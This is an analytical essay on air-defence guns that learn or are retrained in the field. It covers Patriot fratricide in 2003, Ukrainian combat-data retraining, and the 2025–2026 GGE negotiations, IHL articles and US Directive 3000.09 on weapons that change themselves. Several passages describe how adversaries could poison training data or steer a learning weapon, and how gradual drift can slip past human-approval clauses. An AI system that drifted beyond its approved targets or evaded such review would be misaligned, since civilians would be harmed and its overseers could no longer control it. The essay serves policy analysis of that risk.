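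The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18C, which a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April, according to FlightGlobal (2004). By then the Army had put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group. This quick fix had an unexpected result within eleven days, when an officer ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare them, and the order automatically triggered an engagement.

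The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for this war. It would have suited heavy missile attacks, but in thirty days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The value of p in the formula was therefore very different from what the designers had in mind. At least eight of the nine missile engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

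The board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the number was two million, two shoot-downs amount to one error per million observations. Testers would have needed about three million independent trials without a failure to show in advance that the error rate was no higher than that. Ordinary testing could hardly have ruled out errors this rare, even though the system never changed.

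The inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. People could have made that change before the war. A Patriot able to learn from local traffic might also have narrowed its criteria, but setting them in advance would have been simpler. The U.S. Army stated in 2004 that it had since changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics.

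### How people retrain systems in current wars

Armed forces now deal with drift mostly by collecting data in the field and having people retrain the models. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed people to modify and train their models for new or complex environments. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, was at first trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan and proved of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. People then added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

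Ukraine has since built a system for sharing such data. Its Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026, gives developers with a security clearance access to curated visual and thermal images of aerial targets, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models*. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that in March the government began opening battlefield data to allies who want to train drone software. The retraining seems worth the effort. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* cites a think-tank report that retraining public AI models on combat data made Ukrainian drones three or four times as likely to hit their targets.

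There seems to be no reliable public figure for how long Ukraine takes to collect examples of a new target, retrain a model, test it and install it. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the front-line innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks, but that estimate covers all kinds of equipment.

If the enemy changes its drones every thirty days and a checked update takes fourteen, the gun is out of date 47% of the time. If the enemy changes them every fourteen days, the gun is always out of date, but cutting the update time to two days would reduce that to 14% of the time.

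People can sometimes prepare a detector for a change before the enemy makes it. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs. This raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering its score on uncamouflaged ones. The most successful version was trained without any photographs of real camouflaged vehicles, so an enemy would have had no new data to tamper with. But the method works only for changes people can imagine, and the retrained detector still did much worse on camouflaged vehicles than on uncamouflaged ones.

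Retraining can also make a system worse at recognizing things the new data leaves out. In one of Shaya's experiments, a network had to recognize vehicles from an angle 45 degrees away from any in its training, and was right 22.4% of the time. Shaya then trained it on images from the new angle for all but a few types of vehicle. Its accuracy on those few dropped to 9.0%, because it mistook most of them for types it had seen from that angle. An update that taught the gun about four new attack drones might similarly make it worse at recognizing a courier drone left out of the update.

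### Outsiders also shape the data that people use

Security clearances restrict who can handle the data in the Dataroom, but Russian forces still control much of what Ukrainian cameras see. They could paint vehicles, build decoys or use a certain tactic only where they expect Ukraine to film it. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that it is unclear whether armed forces' checks on the origin of training data are adequate.

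Correct labels would not completely solve the problem, because the outsider in Pawlak and colleagues' experiment did damage without changing any labels. Human labels are also not always available. Vilhurin and colleagues put all small drones into one class, partly because people often cannot tell the types apart by ear.

The volume of data makes careful checking difficult. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones collect footage every day. If each recorded only twenty minutes, they would produce 3,000 hours of footage a day, and watching it all once would take 375 people eight hours each. Developers will be tempted to let software choose and label most of the training examples. A human-run update would then have much the same weakness as field learning, though people could still test the finished model before any weapon used it.

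### Jammers that adapt to unfamiliar signals

Some military systems are meant to learn about new threats in the field. Aircraft traditionally carry a library of known enemy radars with a jamming response for each, and engineers on the ground work out a response to anything new. In the 2010s DARPA ran two programmes to automate this work during missions. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures dealt with unfamiliar radars, and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare with unfamiliar radio links. In the radar programme, software was to pick out the unknown signal, infer the threat it posed, generate a jamming signal, and judge from the radar's reaction whether the jamming had worked.

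This is close to a learned threat category, but mistakes usually do less harm. If the software jams a harmless radar, the interference stops when someone switches off the transmitter, whereas nobody can undo a shot at a crop-sprayer. A radar that keeps tracking the aircraft is also a sign that the jamming failed, and there is no similar evidence for the gun.

Jamming errors can still be dangerous. They could blind an airport's radar or cut off an ambulance crew's radio, and a jammer that does nothing may get the pilot killed. An opponent could also pretend that the jamming had worked. Much of the difference between jamming and attacking would disappear if the jammer passed its list of hostile signals to a radar-hunting weapon like Harpy, because an error that had caused only a few minutes of interference could then kill a radar crew. Success with adaptive jammers would therefore be good evidence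 that software can respond quickly to unfamiliar signals, but not that it can safely choose what to destroy.

### Frozen, updated or learning

The table compares three ways to run the gun at the air base.

| | Frozen | Updated by people | Field learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of response to a new drone | None | As long as it takes to collect data, retrain, test and install | Can start the first night, but may take weeks |
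| What outsiders can influence | What the gun encounters | What it encounters, and some of its training data | What it encounters, and through that its later decisions |
| Forecasting its behaviour | One set of tests covers it | Each version needs new tests before use | Requires a forecast of what it will record |
| Forecasting its effects | Requires a forecast of its surroundings | The same, for each version | The same, including how the surroundings will change the gun |

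Field learning can be slower than updates made by people. In the one-dimensional model, a gun that learned in small steps needed at least sixty nights to follow a large change, so people who could deliver a checked update in two weeks would be much faster. Larger steps would let the gun adapt faster but also make it easier to steer.

A gun that has stopped learning is easier to forecast than one that is still learning, but it isn't necessarily safer. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the most cautious adapting model beat the frozen one even under attack. A commander might have to choose between a frozen gun that will probably miss 40% of drones in spring and a learning gun that might miss 20%, or might have learned to shoot at couriers. But the frozen gun's faults are the same every night, so people can measure and plan around them, for example by adding a second sensor or closing the airspace.

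Those measurements go out of date. Winter test results are little help in predicting how a gun will perform in spring if the background has changed as much as it did for Vilhurin and colleagues. Armed forces that freeze a system to make it predictable would have to keep testing it on recent recordings from where they use it, with labels that people have checked. They would need much the same recordings and labels to retrain it.

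When people update the system, it keeps some of the speed of learning in the field, and each version can be tested before it fires. The protection this gives depends on the tests. If the enemy changes its drones every week, the base will want updates every few days, and the easiest way to save time is to test less. If someone installs new parameters every night after looking at the accuracy score for five minutes, the gun is for most purposes the same as one that learns in the field.

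## How much foresight the law requires

The legal question is how much a commander had to know about a gun before switching it on, whether the commander installed new parameters after five minutes of checking or the gun rewrote its own overnight. The main treaty rules set no maximum error rate and do not mention learning. They place different duties on different people, so using a learning gun could comply with some of the rules and violate others.

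### Whom the treaty binds, and to what

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. The gun at the air base learns during normal use, so reviewers would have to consider what it would ordinarily learn near a farming town. They could not dismiss deception as misuse, because enemies normally try to mislead weapons in war.

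Article 51(4) treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that nobody can direct or limit. An occasional miss does not make a weapon indiscriminate in this sense. A gun that has learned to treat crop-sprayers as hostile differs from one that occasionally misses, because its commander switches it on to stop attack drones and it also fires at farmers' aircraft.

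Article 57 places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do what is feasible to verify targets and protect civilians, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, so their duties depend on what information they could get. If the gun keeps a readable record of what it learned overnight, and a commander could have read it in ten minutes but did not, the commander has probably not done everything feasible.

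Armed forces may not benefit from buying guns that keep no such record, because Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. If a gun with a readable record was available, choosing one without it could itself be a failure of precaution.

The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. The ban on indiscriminate attacks and the basic duties of precaution still bind them as customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states. Whether custom also requires weapons reviews is less certain, though the United States has carried them out since the 1970s.

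Criminal liability requires more than poor foresight. Under the protocol, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knew that it would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who did not know what the gun had learned might therefore have violated Article 57 without committing that crime, though the state would still be responsible for that violation.

### Counting the risk that the gun has learned something false

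Article 57 forbids attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, but it does not specify how a commander should weigh a small chance of a large error. Suppose two crop-sprayers pass the air base every day for a thirty-day month. A frozen gun would wrongly fire at one crop-sprayer in twenty. There is a 5% chance that a second gun learned before the month began to fire at every crop-sprayer; otherwise it would fire at none. If nobody intervened, either gun would shoot down an average of three crop-sprayers that month.

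The duty to suspend an attack changes the comparison. If the commander switches the gun off after its first mistake, the frozen gun has about a 95% chance of shooting down a crop-sprayer that month, and the second gun has a 5% chance. The 5% figure assumes that the second gun stopped learning when the month began. If it kept learning and had a new 5% chance of a mistake each day, its chance for the month would rise to 79%. The comparison also assumes that someone recognizes the first mistake right away, which could take days if the wreckage falls outside the perimeter.

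A commander who took "expected" to mean "more likely than not" could ignore a 5% risk, even if the error would kill many people. Weighting harm by its probability seems closer to the purpose of the rule. But that requires estimating the chance that the gun has learned something false, which testers would have trouble doing before deployment.

### Anticipation and perfect prediction

States argued about how to word these duties at the GGE's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. An automatic, unofficial transcript published by the United Nations (2026) records much of the debate. The ICRC told the group that the law requires users to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons" in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this reading, someone has to know what switching on the gun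 at the air base tonight could do to the people nearby, but nobody there needs to know every parameter in it.

Singapore said the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". It cited commentaries in which the ICRC itself accepts assessing a weapon's effects based on its normal, intended or expected use.

The two positions are closer than they seem. The ICRC did not ask for perfect prediction, and Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in the text. They disagreed mainly about what people must still be able to do once the weapon is active. Ireland had proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation, and the ICRC saw its own idea of control over effects in that proposal. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

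Singapore's objection is persuasive for individual shots but much weaker for learning. The gun has to fire within seconds, but it can wait hours before it starts treating a new category, such as gliders, as a threat. People may therefore have time to check the category even when they have no time to check a target.

Norway objected to wording that might treat a determination made before activation as sufficient. It pointed out that Article 57 requires constant care, and so reassessment as circumstances change. A gun that keeps learning is itself one of those changing circumstances, so an assessment made on 1 June could be out of date by mid-June even if the same aircraft flew past every day.

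Norway also wanted to limit how many times a weapon could attack before someone had to authorize it again. If a gun records every object it shoots down as a confirmed threat, requiring a person to check after every five shots would also limit it to five false confirmations between checks. Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit on attacks from the draft, while Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

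Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If the law required only care, a commander who had diligently read the test reports would comply, whatever the gun had since learned to do. If it required capacity, the commander would also need some way to constrain the gun. Israel took nearly the opposite view, saying that the law does not require a human determination for each use and that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits and other measures taken beforehand.

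Several states would have accepted a reasonableness standard. Canada suggested the phrase "effects that can be reasonably anticipated", and Ukraine referred to the reasonable military commander, a standard that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed. The United States said that an assessment of expected civilian harm is always necessary, but that its thoroughness depends on what is feasible, including the time available. A commander can reasonably rely on a test report if the gun has not changed since the test, but that reliance is harder to justify if the commander knows that the gun has been learning for a month.

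### The GGE's clause on machine learning

The GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) made its most direct attempt to regulate field learning in a clause about mission parameters. The 18 December draft of its *Rolling text* (2025) recommended that a weapon should be unable to change these parameters "significantly" unless a human intervened, and it included changes made through "real-time machine learning". The same draft prohibited the use of such weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and recommended reviewing modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

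The draft did not define "mission parameters", so it was unclear whether a threat category counted as one. A neighbouring clause listed types of targets among the things people could restrict. If a commander restricts a gun to "hostile small drones", adding gliders to that class arguably stays within the restriction, but if the restriction names four models of drone, adding gliders clearly changes it.

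The word "significantly" created another gap in the clause. In the one-dimensional model of a threat category, no single object moves the centre by more than 0.01, which nobody would call significant, but after three hundred such steps the gun would fire at crop-sprayers. The clause could prevent this only if people compared the gun with the last approved version rather than the previous night's.

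The term "real-time" was less of a problem. A gun whose software is retrained on a server at midnight does not learn in real time in the usual sense, but the draft mentioned real-time learning only as an example.

Observers, including states outside the convention and civil society groups, discussed the text online on 28 January. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some objected to the word "significantly". Some also wanted the text to require new training and technical support when AI systems change, since developers update them continuously. Others noticed that earlier language on predictability was gone, and one delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. A few complained that the draft treated legal reviews as recommendations. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates that Article 36 already obliges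 states to review weapons.

The chair's July draft report addressed predictability again. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and also covered traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 36 as ensuring that only a human could change the system's "target and mission parameters". If the draft did name targets separately, it would have removed much of the doubt about whether a threat category counted as one of these parameters.

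### What states wanted to change

By the time delegates debated the clause in September, the chair's suggested wording barred "substantial" modification of mission parameters unless a human executed or authorized it. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Arab Emirates supported this wording, while others objected for various reasons.

Belgium worried that "a human" could mean anyone, including an employee of the manufacturer who approves a new set of parameters proposed by the weapon. It wanted the approval to come from a human operating the system. At the air base, that person would know that the courier firm has just changed its aircraft, but might not be able to tell what an update has done to a neural network.

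Israel wanted to replace the condition of human authorization with a ban on modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL" (international humanitarian law). It argued that lawful updates may take place within legal and technical limits set in advance, without real-time human involvement. This is close to the case for bounded learning, except that the limit is lawfulness, which a gun's sensors cannot measure. Either the software would have to judge whether attacking gliders was lawful, or people would have to judge this before it learned to attack them. Israel's wording would work best for changes that people had already assessed as a class, such as better aiming.

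China was concerned that the clause might lead to constant human control during an operation. The United States called it problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective", but did not elaborate in that statement. The next day, in a discussion of legal reviews, Mexico shared the worries of Belgium and others about the word "substantial", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Mexico also supported predictability, explainability and traceability.

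### What survived the last night

Diplomats made the final changes behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, removing requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that humans review targets identified by AI. Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and adds that references to design and development are also gone.

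The clause on mission parameters probably survived in some form. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last recorded session before the report's adoption, Turkey said that paragraph 36(d) "does not preclude autonomous functions" within mission parameters that a human has already authorized, including for self-protection and navigation. The clause had apparently moved to that paragraph, and neither Human Rights Watch nor the Washington Post report lists it among the deletions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, but none of these accounts quotes its final wording on mission parameters, where a word like "substantially" could determine how much a gun may learn.

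Turkey's statement also suggests that paragraph 32 remained. In the July draft, that paragraph banned the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. According to another United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair later told states preparing the November conference that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

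The group therefore seems to have dropped the requirement for predictable behaviour and kept one for foreseeable effects. This is consistent with Articles 51 and 57, which are about effects. The change would make little difference to the gun on the barge. Near the town, it is still necessary to forecast the gun's behaviour because the effects depend on it, but reviewers no longer have an explicit standard of predictability that they could ask engineers to meet.

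Turkey stated in its reservations that it understands "must" in the report to reflect only existing obligations, and to bind each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It would conduct legal reviews on the same basis, and it did not accept that the text states settled customary law. If other states read the report this way, its wording on learning would add little to the legal arguments already available to the enemy's lawyers and the base's own lawyers.

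The chair also recorded that a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if people choose the category of target, as long as the system determines which objects within the category to attack. The gun at the air base would therefore qualify before it had learned anything. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that the meaning of target selection has received little attention in two years of debate about the definition. This is a problem for field learning, because creating a category is a decision that comes before the selection of any target.

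### Two more years of drafting

The September report is not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* points out, and it left the next step to the convention's Review Conference in November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The group should therefore finish by late 2028.

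This was less than many states wanted. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to treaty negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. But the convention works by consensus. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the participants agreed on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement.

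The ICRC responded by again urging states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The new group could restore the July wording on predictability, but the states that removed it in September can block it again. A narrower clause on threat categories might have a better chance, because states would not have to agree on how predictable a whole weapon must be. It could require a person to approve any change in the kinds of object a weapon may attack. China may be open to this, since it objected to the September draft's limits on scale, duration and area but suggested keeping the reference to types of targets.

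### US policy on weapons that change

American policy is stricter about changes to a weapon than the US position in Geneva might suggest. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023, requires new verification and testing when an autonomous weapon changes after its operational tests, including changes caused by machine learning. Testers have to check that the weapon still has its safety features and still works as intended. Read literally, the directive would require new tests after each update to a weapon that keeps learning after deployment.

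The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets. The gun at the air base might qualify if someone supervised it, but it would still need testing. The rule on retesting is especially important for guns of this kind because they would skip the senior review.

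The executive branch can change the directive without Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and IANS reports that the new version had not appeared by late September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. For weapons that learn in the field, it would matter more whether any revision still requires people to test changes the weapon makes to itself.

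Other American documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April, which says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Neither statement is about learning, and a system could be completely autonomous without learning after deployment.

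### Whether a new drone type would pass

Suppose the gun at the air base records six unfamiliar gliders during an attack on Sunday night. It groups them, labels the group a threat, and from Monday will fire at anything similar. No one has approved the change. The table shows how each standard applies to this case.

| Standard | Would the new category pass? |
|---|---|
| Article 36 | Only if the earlier review covered attacks on gliders, or a new one takes place before the gun fires at any |
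| Article 51(4) | Probably on the barge. At the air base, only if other limits keep civilian gliders safe |
| Article 57 | Only if the commander can find out about the category and judge the risk before activating the gun |
| December 2025 clause | No, if target types are mission parameters and a new type is a significant change |
| July 2026 draft on predictability | Probably not, unless tests had shown which categories the gun would form |
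| Israel's proposed wording | Yes, if the change would not lead to unlawful attacks |
| Turkey's reading of paragraph 36(d) | Perhaps, if people had already authorized attacks on all small aircraft |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not until the changed gun has passed new tests |

The answer under Turkey's reading is uncertain, partly because Turkey's examples were self-protection and navigation, which are very different from choosing what to attack. A state that wanted field learning could use that reading to set the mission parameters as broadly as possible, such as "any uncrewed aircraft within two kilometres". Those parameters would cover both the gliders and the crop-sprayers, and a commander who authorized such a broad target type near farmland would have trouble satisfying Article 57.

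Human approval would solve only part of the problem. If an officer looked at the recordings on Monday and approved the glider category, the change would satisfy the December clause, but the officer would have to know whether a local gliding club flies at weekends. The change would also need new tests under the American directive, and another legal review if the earlier one had not considered gliders.

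A gradual shift in an existing category is harder to catch under these rules. If the gun slowly learned to include crop-sprayers in "hostile small drone", the December clause might never apply. Articles 51 and 57 would still apply in full, because they cover the aircraft the gun shoots down, whatever its category is called. But the commander can comply with them only by detecting the shift before the gun fires, which means testing the gun's current version against recordings of crop-sprayers, even on mornings when the software reports no important change.
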